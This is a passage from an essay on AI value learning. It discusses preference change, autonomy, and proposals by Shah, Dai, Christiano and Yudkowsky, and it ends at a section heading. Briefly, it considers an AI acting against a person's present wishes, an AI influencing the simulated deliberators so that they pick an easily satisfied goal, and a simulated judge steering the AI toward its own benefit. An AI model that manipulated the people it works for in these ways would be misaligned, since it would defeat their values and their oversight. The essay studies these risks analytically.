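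The researchers could also build a world in which the teacher can exchange one past for the other, as Amin and Singh's omnipotent learner might. Her choice would link the scales, but she has to make it with one set of values or the other. Broome says that he would rather have an academic's life and character than a financial adviser's, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. He realises that as an adviser he would not value knowledge as he does now, but his current values decide his answer. In the same way, the teacher might prefer past A when she remembers A and past B when she remembers B, which would give the researchers two contradictory links.

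### Preferences that change with the outcome

The same difficulty comes up in ordinary decisions. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a person who is considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that her own falls short, and prefer to be single. If she stays single, she will have less exacting standards and prefer to be married. Bykvist represents such cases with a grid, in which a positive number means that she favours a life and a negative number that she disfavours it:

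| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitude if she is married | −2 | 0 |
| Her attitude if she is single | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she leads, she prefers the other one. If her preferences are the standard for what is better for her, the standard changes with the life she chooses, so she cannot use it to choose between them. Bykvist's other example has the opposite pattern. A philosopher can either teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever life he picks, so his later approval cannot show that he picked the better one.

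It might seem safe to rely at least on preferences that she would have in both of the lives she is comparing. Bykvist shows that this can go wrong too. Take three possible lives, and suppose she would rank them as follows, best first:

| If she leads | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Life 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Life 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Life 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

She would prefer life 1 to life 2 whether she lived life 1 or life 2, life 2 to life 3 whether she lived life 2 or life 3, and life 3 to life 1 whether she lived life 3 or life 1. So life 1 is better for her than life 2, which is better than life 3, which is better than life 1, although the ranking she would have in each life is consistent. No utility function can represent this ordering, because the number for life 1 would have to be greater than itself.

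More information would not always remove the disagreement. Bykvist accepts that a bachelor may lose interest in marriage when he learns that he would not like being married. But if the bachelor thinks marriage is sacred, his ideal does not depend on whether he will still hold it later. People can likewise want to be honest in ten years even if they will have stopped caring about honesty by then.

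Bykvist proposes that each possible self judge only the life it would lead. In the marriage case this means comparing −2 with 6, so she should stay single. The signs alone settle this case, because she would dislike being married and like being single. If she would like both lives, Bykvist has to compare how strongly two possible selves want their own lives. He considers such comparisons commonplace, since we understand what it means to say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. But people who say this judge by words, faces and tone of voice, and assume that these mean roughly the same from Jane as from Jake. An observer of simulated lives could record all this evidence and would have to make the same assumption about the teacher's two selves.

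In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve further objects to judging each life by the preferences that go with it. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. Voorhoeve scales each set of preferences from 0 for the worst possible life to 1 for the best. As an artist, Paul gives his present life 0.8 and the life of a successful banker with a banker's preferences 0.3. Once he was that banker, he would give it 1. If each life is judged by its own preferences, the change is an improvement from 0.8 to 1, and an AI that used this standard would have a reason to turn Paul into a banker against his present wishes. If his present preferences are the standard for both lives, the change is a loss, but Paul the banker would then have to live by a standard he no longer accepts.

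Averaging over time does not solve the problem. Suppose Paul has an artist's preferences for thirty years and a banker's for ten, and each set counts according to how long he has it. Evening classes in art appreciation would then be good for him even if, as a banker, he saw no value in them. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and the means to keep or develop the values they want. Such a list would not depend on Paul's changing preferences, but somebody would have to write it and decide how much each item counts, which the AI was supposed to learn from the data.

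Voorhoeve's rule for fixing the scales is also a choice because, as he notes, we set the zeros and units. If the best life always counts as 1 and the worst as 0, a past that left the teacher hardly caring where she lives has as much influence as one that would make her miserable in the wrong house. In *Choosing for changing selves*, Pettigrew proposes that someone making a decision such as whether to adopt a child should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. This approach also needs a rule for how much each self counts.

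### Whether the new values are the person's own

Dai's remark that people with other experiences become different people suggests a second objection. Even if researchers could link the scales, the values that an invented past produces might not be the teacher's own, and an AI working for her would then have no reason to act on them.

Saying that she has become a different person is not enough. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) separates two things this could mean. One is that the original person no longer exists. Hawkins argues against this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which your captors will erase your mind, fill it with false memories until you think you are someone else, and then torture you. Hawkins thinks it makes sense to fear the torture, which suggests that you would still be there to suffer it.

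It could also mean that the same person now has a new character, but this can be good for them. Hawkins imagines Sharon, a painter with severe depression who has come to see her illness as a sign of her gift. A drug would cure her, but it would also change her personality, and she would give up painting for work she found just as fulfilling. Sharon does not want the drug, yet Hawkins finds it plausible that taking it would be good for her. Theories that define the self by its core values, many of them inspired by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, include no account of how much change makes a new self. So even a drastic change in values does not show that the new values should be discounted, and the objection has to depend on how the change came about.

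In everyday life, this kind of worry arises about people who want little because they have had little to choose from. The social theorist Jon Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences, and illustrates them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Past B may be an example, because a girl at boarding school might come to enjoy solitude just because her family was out of reach. Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who has tried both company and solitude, and has learned which suits her, will tend to keep her preference when her options change, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse. Researchers could simulate ten sociable years for the teacher after boarding school and see whether she still wanted to be alone. If she did not, they could not be sure whether she had recovered from an adaptation or had adapted again, this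 time to having company.

Voorhoeve sets aside changes of preference that result from coercion, oppression, very limited circumstances or interference with a person's ability to think, since these might discredit the person's later view of their own welfare. An invented past could describe a free and comfortable life without any of these, but the researchers would still have planted the memories of it.

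The philosopher Alfred Mele uses cases of manipulation to test whether it matters how a person came to have her values. Ann is an academic who works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has many other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly remove Beth's values and install a copy of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and thinks and chooses in the same way, and she approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele nevertheless holds that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

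John Christman, another philosopher, similarly argued that a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on that development rationally, with nothing inhibiting her reflection. The teacher with an invented past can reflect only on a development that never happened. The researchers could tell her the truth and ask whether she objects, but her answer would depend on the values they had given her.

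*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the same weakness in a test of when governments may nudge their citizens, or steer their choices without forcing them. The test is whether the citizens themselves would judge the nudge to be legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the concern that some nudges lead people into experiences that change their values, and that these people approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values changed.

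Frankfurt held that a value's history makes no difference to whether it is someone's own. In his view, a desire is someone's own if she identifies with it, which means roughly that on reflection she wants to have it and to act on it. On this view, Beth's values are as much her own as Ann's, and the teacher's taste for solitude is hers if she endorses it, whoever wrote her childhood. Frankfurt argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it does not matter whether they are natural causes or the deliberate work of other people.

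The historical view held by Mele and Christman faces a difficulty, because nobody chooses their real past either. The teacher did not pick her parents, her school or her first language, and she acquired many of her values before she could question them. A defender of the view can answer that a real childhood gives people chances to resist. Children argue with their parents, meet other families and reject some of what they have learned. Someone with an invented past only remembers having such arguments, and the researchers decided who won them. This is a good reply for most childhoods, but some real childhoods give people very little chance to resist, and we do not usually conclude that the adults who had them have no values of their own.

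Mele's case is also persuasive partly because the brainwashers destroyed values that Beth already had. If the researchers instead created a simulated person who had past B from the start, they would not be overriding any earlier values, and it would be hard to deny that her values were her own. But she would not be the retired teacher, so the AI would have learned what somebody else wants.

A value may also depend on believing the false memories behind it. Suppose the teacher enjoys solitude because she remembers happy afternoons in a school library that never existed. She might stop enjoying it if she learned the truth, and the researchers could test this by telling her. If she still enjoys solitude, the value no longer depends on the false belief that caused it. Frankfurt could then accept the value as hers, but Mele would still ask whether the researchers had bypassed her control over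 her own mind.

Philosophers have not settled this question, and Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, says they have hardly considered the questions that changing preferences raise about autonomy. The answer determines which records an AI could use. If Frankfurt is right, the values from every invented past count as long as the person endorses them, and the researchers still have many sets of values with no common scale. If Mele and Christman are right, many of the records made with invented pasts are not evidence of the person's own values, and the researchers would have to discard data that were supposed to solve the problem of distributional shift.

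## Starting from the present person

The conflict between the retired teacher's two invented pasts disappears if the researchers don't change her real past. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah suggested this kind of approach. The researchers would keep all of a person's real memories and add invented ones only from today onward. They would treat everything up to now as part of the person, and the AI would infer a utility function from what that person does in many simulated worlds.

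Let m₀ stand for everything the teacher really remembers today, and h for an invented stretch of life after today. The AI would then learn only from

π(a | m₀ + h, e)

where h and e change from run to run and m₀ never does. Past A, with the crowded house, and past B, with the boarding school, both drop out because m₀ contains her one real childhood.

### What the real memories save

This restriction removes most of the possible pasts. If a life has forty either-or turning points and the teacher has already passed thirty of them, about a thousand (2^10) continuations remain instead of a trillion pasts.

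The remaining records are also the ones an AI would need to act for her. The AI might move her to another country or let her live for three centuries, but she will still have had the same childhood. What she would have wanted after a different childhood is therefore irrelevant to any decision the AI can still make about her.

The bookkeeper from Leeds is a harder case. Her invented memories can no longer include growing up in the city where nobody has worked for two hundred years, so they have to explain how she got there. She might remember falling ill, being frozen by doctors, and waking up in the city ten years ago. By now she knows her way around, but she lives there as an immigrant. An AI that acts for her only needs to learn what she would choose as an immigrant, because she could only ever arrive as one. But her choices would be a poor guide to what people born in the city want, and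 this approach can't be applied to people who do not exist yet, because they have no present self to start from.

Shah's suggestion also weakens the objection that the values would not be the person's own. Mele's brainwashers removed Beth's values, whereas the bookkeeper keeps hers and remembers any later changes to them. The researchers would still be writing ten years of her memories, including any changes of mind. With unlimited computing power, they could avoid this by letting her live through the ten years in the simulation, where they would decide what happened to her but not how she reacted.

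### Why start today?

Shah suspected that some people would find the present an arbitrary place to start. The teacher might have hated the thought of a quiet cottage when she was forty and had two small children. If the researchers scanned her in the week after her sister's funeral, every simulated life would begin in grief. The best reason for starting from the present is that the AI can only affect what comes next, but the day somebody switches it on is still arbitrary. The researchers could start from several dates in the same year and compare the results. If the results differed, they would need a rule for choosing between them.

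Shah's larger worry was that a person's values may not yet be settled. The teacher might grow fond of company in one continuation of her life and of solitude in another. Her two possible futures would then have no common scale, which was already the problem with her two possible pasts.

Lukas, the commenter who thought he might have turned out differently if he had read Yudkowsky before Singer, was more hopeful. He identified with his considered life goals much more than with the comfort, romance and esteem that an observer might infer from his behaviour. He hoped the order of new arguments alone would very rarely decide whether something he now considers very important stays important or stops mattering at all. He also hoped that wherever his values ended up, they would cluster around what matters most to him today. He thought open values were possible for most people, though not everyone,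 and were not necessarily bad.

In Shah's imagined setting, the researchers could test this hope by running the same person through every possible order of the arguments. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If nearly every run ended with the same priorities, Lukas would be right about that person.

Smaller shifts would often do little harm. Suppose the teacher values the bungalow at 0.55 after one order of arguments and at 0.45 after another. An AI choosing between the bungalow and an even chance of the cottage or the flat would choose differently in the two cases, but a wrong choice would leave her only 0.05 worse off. The danger is greater when a powerful AI can bring about extreme outcomes, because two sets of values that differ little over bungalows may differ greatly over such outcomes.

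Lukas made his hope conditional on nobody putting outside pressure on him that was not designed to help him. The Arbital entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* has a similar condition, allowing more arguments only if they are not "hacking my brain". Both conditions require a line between persuasion and manipulation, but a good teacher and a con artist both think about the order in which they tell people things. Lukas also found it tricky to weigh keeping his goals against staying open to progress in philosophy, and a person who refused to hear any new argument would fully satisfy his hope.

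### Dai's two stages

Dai thought that people themselves could say under what conditions they want to work out their values. He proposed learning the utility function in two stages:

1. The AI learns from the present person how they want their life to go until they have worked out their full utility function. They might want a safe and supportive place to think, other people to talk to, and help from the AI with philosophical problems, but no strong attempts to steer them.
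2. The AI works out which future lives fit this description and how likely each one is, and learns the full utility function only from those lives.

In Shah's version, the researchers still have to choose the continuations, but Dai gives this choice to the person whose values the AI is learning. She might ask for five years near her sister, with a good library and no salesmen. The AI would then ignore how she behaves in lives where a cult recruits her or she is too poor to think about anything but rent.

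Shah replied that this was still ambitious value learning. The AI would use a very small part of the complete human policy, namely the person's present answers about how their life should go and their behaviour in the lives they prefer. He compared the two stages to the search procedure that programmers built into AlphaGo Zero, a program that otherwise taught itself to play Go. Building in a structure means building in a mistake model, and Shah thought that in Dai's model people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they say how they want their life to go.

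Shah thought this mistake model was better than most and could work, but he gave an example of how it might fail. People say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, but perhaps they would be better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about.

Dai conceded that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go, or at least not choosing as well as he could. He said he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he did not know how to safely let an AI argue with him about his values. If he knew how, he might well let it, which would save him the trouble and risk of working out his values alone. Shah agreed that the AI would therefore not find the true utility function, but thought it might find one close enough for a great future.

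Dai's mistake is probably one of the less dangerous ones, because someone who turns down safe help loses time but can accept the help later. Someone who accepts unsafe help may lose the values they would need to notice the damage. Other people might make worse mistakes in the first stage. For example, a member of a strict sect could ask for a life in which nobody questions the sect's teachings, and the AI would then learn the full utility function only from lives without such questions.

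Dai does not say what the AI should do if the preferred lives lead to different values. Suppose eight in ten of those lives leave the teacher valuing the bungalow at 0.7 and the rest leave her valuing it at 0.2. The average is 0.6, but averaging assumes a common scale, which her choices do not provide. As an alternative, Dai suggested building an AI that was very good at answering philosophical questions, including confused ones, and simply asking it, "What is my utility function?"

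### A simulated person with an unlimited computer

Dai's second stage is close to an earlier proposal, Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which turns the whole deliberation into a mathematical definition. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by referring to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano did not consider his proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

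Christiano's *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a short post that opened a long discussion of the idea, and his replies there explain how it works:

1. The designers define H, a mathematical model of a particular person's brain. They could define it as whatever model an exhaustive search would find to explain a set of brain scans.
2. They define T, an ideal computer with no limits. A formal description of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory would be enough.
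3. H uses T for as long as H likes.
4. The process ends by producing a number, U.
5. The AI acts so as to make U as high as possible.

The number can depend on what the AI does because the people inside the definition can simulate the AI and its world, watch it reason, and set U accordingly. They might give a high number only if the AI replaces itself with a better kind of agent.

Nobody has to carry out steps 3 and 4. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a later critique, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. Mathematicians can still say a good deal about that number, and an AI could likewise have sound beliefs about U. For instance, it could expect that torturing people would lower U.

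H keeps all the person's real memories up to the scan and gets no false ones. H decides everything that happens afterwards, so the choice that Dai gives the person before the deliberation starts becomes part of the deliberation here. Christiano's practical motive was to let people who fear a catastrophe concentrate on preventing it and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

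### What might go wrong inside and outside

Several commenters worried about what would happen to H. One imagined kidnapping Christiano and keeping him in a box for the rest of his life to answer a moral question, and suggested that he might become mentally ill after ten years or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by building an extremely pleasant place to work and a community to work with, perhaps from copies of themselves or other people.

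But this power also creates dangers. Early decisions about the environment would influence all later ones, so small differences at the start might lead to very different values. H might also stop working on the problem and live for pleasure. One commenter thought this could begin innocently, with H creating an attractive companion. Another thought it was far too hard for one person to create and organise a society of simulated people and keep everyone's values, including H's, from drifting.

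Christiano pointed out that H's values might also change because someone who found an apparently infinite computer would soon realise that they were in a hypothetical situation. He expected that this would change his own view of how much people in hypothetical situations matter. So even a person with true memories might not have the values they would have in an ordinary life. The discovery would matter even more if people's values are largely selfish. If the teacher wants above all to be comfortable, her simulated copy may want comfort for itself, and set U so that the AI serves the simulation at the real teacher's expense.

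Another objection is that if the people inside reason about what the AI will do, the AI might behave in ways that lead them to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. One commenter answered that the deliberation should take no input from the AI until the people inside know how to handle it safely.

The AI may also be unable to work out anything useful about U. A critic imagined replacing the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that nobody could in practice turn back into the scans. T could recover the scans by trying every possibility, so the definition would still pick out the same U. We would still expect torture to lower U, but the AI could not discover this from the definition. Christiano replied that the AI could borrow people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI with limited computing power could form a usable model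 of a person even from the scans themselves. This worry is less serious for an AI that has learned from human writing, because it would know a lot about people before it saw the definition.

The model of the brain is also a weak point. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* applies to it the warning that "all models are wrong, but some are useful". A model that predicts the teacher's next sentence well might still contain small errors that grow over a thousand years of reflection.

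*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes the more basic objection that Christiano hands the problem to simulated people instead of explaining how to extrapolate values. It proposes finding the procedure people use to make decisions, idealising it by its own criteria, and giving the resulting utility function to the AI. This would explain more than Christiano's proposal does, if anyone could do it. But doing so requires knowing which parts of the procedure are mistakes, and Christiano's simulated people would at least have time to debate which parts those are.

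In a later comment in the discussion *Human Minds are Fragile*, Christiano (evidently the writer) separated two ideas in the 2012 post. He thought other work had mostly superseded the boxed model of a person. He considered the other idea more important, which was to extrapolate someone's values from what they would do in a favourable environment. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, he imagined a person who can question a machine that perfectly imitates them, while the imitated person can also question such a machine, and so on. He considered this the best precise model of a person's enlightened judgement for the time being, though "a pretty problematic" one. Someone who answers a single question has little time to drift, but errors could still build up along the chain.

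### Coherent extrapolated volition

Lukas, Dai and Christiano each considered one person at a time. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should begin by working out what humanity as a whole would want. Volition here means what someone would choose if they were better placed to choose. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes as if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would look for agreement among these extrapolated wishes.

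Taken literally, the clause about growing up describes a past that never happened. Two families who have feuded for generations might have no feud if they had grown up together, and they would probably want to share the well they now fight over. An AI could learn this only by giving them an altered past, and Dai's objection would then apply in full, because the families at peace might have different values from the real ones.

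Yudkowsky's own explanation is mostly about development, not childhood. He wants the AI to model how people affect each other, rather than extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. The AI has to include the social forces that make people nicer, but it may leave out influences that people would not want included. When he discusses humanity growing up farther and making more decisions, he is describing the future. On this reading, the families keep their memories of the feud and spend simulated years talking it over. They might make peace or find new reasons to quarrel.

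A contributor to the online discussion *CEV* argued that the clause only hides this difficulty, because the further we extrapolate people, the harder it is for their wishes to agree. One suggestion in the same discussion was to find the wishes people share first and extrapolate afterwards. The AI would then have more agreement to work with, but some of it might rest on errors everyone currently makes.

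### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky has terms for the ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread means the result is unpredictable. Your volition about bananas has some spread if there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want one tomorrow, and the teacher's values have some spread if they depend on which argument she hears first. Muddle means the result contradicts itself, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you did not. Bykvist's woman who prefers to be single if she marries and married if she stays single is muddled in this sense.

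Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky illustrates distance by imagining Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has to say how an AI should work. Fred would need years of education, different versions of him would probably design different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those versions as himself. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who may care whether a mathematical pattern eventually dies out. Education can lead people to care about things they could not have imagined before.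 But Fred's present wishes already settle some questions, since he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he has never heard of the solar system or paperclips.

This suggests trusting distant versions of people more when they object than when they make demands. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not made yet, the AI should leave the options open. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

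These rules are the most direct answer to Shah's worry about open values, because they include what to do when the same person could develop several different sets of values. Yudkowsky was less sure of the rules by the end of the essay. He thought those on agreement and influence might be features of a good future society, but feared that including them in the AI's starting procedure might make later improvements too difficult.

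The rules also require a measure of how strong each preference is. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. To apply this, the AI has to compare how much different people care, but choices alone do not put their preferences on one scale.

### The four proposals compared

| Proposal | Memories kept | Who picks the new experiences | Output used | What it assumes |
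|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's continuations | All real ones up to today | The researchers | Whatever the person says and does afterwards | A sound mistake model, and values that depend little on the continuation |
| Dai's two stages | All real ones up to today | The person, by describing the life they want while they think | The description, then behaviour in lives that fit it | People are right about how they want to work out their values |
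| Christiano's indirect normativity | All real ones up to the brain scan | The simulated person | The number that ends the deliberation | The person stays sane and well-meaning, and the AI can reason about the result |
| Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition | All real ones, unless "grown up farther together" means a changed past | The AI, following a procedure that people would endorse | Wishes on which the extrapolated people agree | Enough agreement, and a starting procedure good enough to correct itself |

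Yudkowsky also wants people's wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI would ask whether Fred wants a desire included before acting on it. Shah's criticism of Dai applies too, because the AI has to trust Fred's answer to that question before it knows which of his other answers are mistakes. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky lets the procedure rewrite itself, but the first version still determines which rewrites are accepted.

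The teacher's real memories show which childhood she had, but they do not help an AI that also has to act for her neighbours, because their real childhoods may differ as much as pasts A and B.

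## Judging by someone who has lived each life

An AI that acts for people with different childhoods needs a standpoint from which to compare their lives. Philosophers looked for one long before AI researchers did, and many held that what is good for you is what you would want if you vividly knew what every life open to you is like. This is called a full-information account of well-being. Its defenders offered it as a theory of what "good for you" means, and nobody expected to carry it out. With Shah's simulated lives, researchers could try, by putting the retired teacher through one life after another and asking her which was best.

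### From desires to full information

The simplest theory of this kind says that something is good for you if you want it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two counterexamples. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart although they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but would love it. Both would have different desires if they knew more.

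Sobel traces the remedy to John Stuart Mill, who thought people who knew two options well should decide which was better. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Richard Brandt (1979) based a form of utilitarianism on what people would desire if they were fully informed, and John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi defended similar views.

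Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why these accounts end up requiring first-hand experience. To choose between two films, you need to know how each would affect you, and only someone who has seen them knows that. The same goes for lives. On the resulting account, something is good for me if I would desire it under four conditions:

- I have full information about all the lives available to me.
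- I am able to understand this information.
- I have experienced all these lives.
- I am instrumentally rational, meaning that I choose effective means to my ends.

But a judge who meets these conditions may want things that are of no use to me. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants to prove a difficult one. That hardly makes proving it good for the labourer. Peter Railton's version (1986) therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. In this version, my good is what my informed self would want me to want, if he considered my situation with full and vivid knowledge and made no errors of reasoning. The labourer's informed self might, for example, advise the labourer to learn chess.

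Shemmer objects that the adviser needs some standard for giving advice. If the adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer, we would suspect him of spite rather than conclude that hard work is good for the labourer. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but a benevolent person wants what is good for somebody else, and the theory was supposed to explain what is good for somebody. Christiano's simulated person raises the same problem, because he might set the AI's goal for his own comfort.

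### Lives that nobody can value in advance

The judge needs to live each life only if descriptions are not enough, and L. A. Paul has given the best-known argument that they are not. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) explains her terms. An experience is epistemically transformative if you cannot know what it is like without having it, and this includes your emotions and attitudes as well as the raw sensation. It is personally transformative if it changes your point of view so radically that you value outcomes differently afterwards.

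L. A. Paul's main example is having a child, which she thinks both teaches people what parenthood is like and changes what they value. Expected utility theory requires prospective parents to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. They may know the probabilities from statistics, but in Paul's view they have no values to multiply them by. After the birth they can assess parenthood, but with a parent's values.

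L. A. Paul suggests that people base such choices on whether they want to find out what the experience is like, since they can put a value on the discovery. This might help a couple decide, but an AI would learn from their choice only how curious they are.

Chang thinks that strictly transformative experiences are very rare, and that we can know what most experiences are like before we have them. An aunt who has spent every summer with her nephews knows a good deal about parenthood. Gaining sight may be a better candidate for a transformative experience. Chang describes Mike May, who broke downhill skiing records while blind. After 43 years of blindness he regained some of his sight, and then had trouble picking out a Coke can in a shop.

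If Chang is right, a judge would need to live through only the unusual lives and could assess the rest from descriptions. But descriptions are least likely to convey the unfamiliar lives that Shah wanted to simulate.

### Sobel's dilemma

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no judge could do what these accounts require. He claims that a judge can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave the judge unable to experience another without bias. The judge must either remember the earlier lives while living the later ones or forget them, and Sobel argues that neither works.

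Suppose the teacher has to compare a devout life with a secular one. In the devout life she prays every morning, runs a soup kitchen and dies expecting to see her husband again. In the secular life she spends her Sundays walking in the hills, argues with her friends about politics and dies content with the one life she had. A woman who had lived only the devout life would rate her life 9 out of 10, and a woman who had lived only the secular life would rate hers 8.

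A judge who lives the lives one after another brings her memories of each into the next. If she lives the secular life first, she prays in church while remembering decades of finding such prayers absurd. She also remembers dying and then waking up in another simulation, so she can't wonder about heaven as other believers do. If she lives the devout life first, her Sunday walks in the secular one feel like skipping church. Either way, she doesn't experience the later life as its owner would, so she rates a different life from the one she was supposed to assess.

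The researchers could instead wipe her memory before each life. She would then experience both as their owners do, but there would be two judges, and each would see the other life from outside. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Procedure | Devout life | Secular life | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In series, devout life first | 9 | 5 | devout |
| In series, secular life first | 4 | 8 | secular |
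| Memory wiped, devout woman rates both | 9 | 3 | devout |
| Memory wiped, secular woman rates both | 2 | 8 | secular |
| Memory wiped, each woman rates her own life | 9 | 8 | unclear |

Someone who lives the two lives in series rates whichever came first higher. Someone who found her first life stifling might prefer the second, but the order would still affect her verdict. Averaging the two orders gives both lives 6.5, but half of the ratings in that average are for versions of the devout and secular lives that no ordinary believer or unbeliever leads.

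In the last row, each woman rates only what she knows, which seems fairer, but somebody has to put the two ratings on one scale. The devout woman may reserve a 10 for saints, while the secular woman would give a 10 to any life she would gladly repeat.

The obvious judge is the teacher herself, once the researchers have restored all her memories. Sobel replies that suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike living it. The teacher also has no neutral standpoint from which to combine verdicts on the two lives, because she remembers being certain in one that God heard her and in the other that nobody did. If she ends up a believer, she will probably think the secular life was wasted, and if she ends up an unbeliever, she will think the devout life rested on a mistake. If she is undecided, she will judge each life without the conviction that mattered most to the woman who lived it.

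Sobel has further worries about this judge. Recovering the memories of so many lives at once might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody who still resembled the teacher would. She might also have known lives so good that she thinks the teacher would be better off dead, as some people might think about themselves after a severe brain injury. This worry seems less serious, because her contempt may come from the contrast between the lives rather than from anything wrong with the ordinary one. It is also unclear when to idealise the teacher, since her informed self at forty might disagree with her informed self at seventy.

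But a judge probably doesn't always need to appreciate a life as its owner does. A heroin addict may think heroin is wonderful, but sharing that craving gives a judge no better reason to recommend the drug. Still, a judge who has never felt drawn to faith or parenthood does seem to be missing something relevant. Researchers would need a mistake model to tell which lives improve her judgment and which distort it, and they had hoped that consulting her would let them do without one.

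### Whether the judge speaks for the person

Suppose someone could live all the lives and still reach a single verdict. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks why the actual person should accept it. Rosati assumes internalism, the requirement that something can be good for you only if you could care about it, at least when you are calm and have the information ordinarily available. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that internalism is appealing because, if your good could be unconnected to your motives, it would be hard to see why you should take an interest in it.

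A fully informed adviser may fail this requirement because acquiring the information changes her. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with the friends to grasp how they feel about this. But if the person herself has no empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants it.

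The comparison with chocolate seems a little unfair. Through empathy, the adviser learns a fact about the friends, that they are hurt, whereas from a taste for chocolate she would learn only how the pie tastes to people who like chocolate. Rosati does not insist that the adviser be the same person in the ordinary sense. She thinks the adviser could have authority if her standpoint addressed the concerns that made us want a wider view. But Rosati adds that so many changes of personality might also give the adviser traits that the original person would find repugnant.

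Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. In Norlin's account, choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one does not change your taste for the other. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because each life cultivates or destroys the sensibility needed to appreciate it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would need to have no personality of her own, and so would have no basis for preferring either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine.

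Loeb is sceptical even of Railton's adviser. He thinks that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that even its wishes for that person might have no bearing on her good. He also worries that learning enough would take many lifetimes, and that a judge who lived so many lives might become bored or bitter. We could instead require the adviser to know only what the science of the person's own day had discovered, but then a person's good would depend on when they lived. For example, heavy smoking might have been good for a man in 1900 and bad for his grandson, although it did the same damage to their lungs.

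One of Rosati's objections is that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu gives a fairly good reply in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, arguing that personal ideals are part of a person's motives. A father who often wants to shout at his children may also want to become someone who doesn't, and his informed self can start from both desires.

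Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. The informed self now wants his original self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the original self to convert just because he heard about this wish. Shemmer therefore requires that the adviser be able to justify any advice to the person advised, or else to someone that person has good reason to trust. This would protect the secular and devout teachers from advisers of the opposite outlook, but it would also leave an AI without advice on the question that most divides the two lives. Shemmer concludes that the desires an adviser could reasonably recommend do not match what we ordinarily think of as a person's good.

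### Settling for less than a perfect judge

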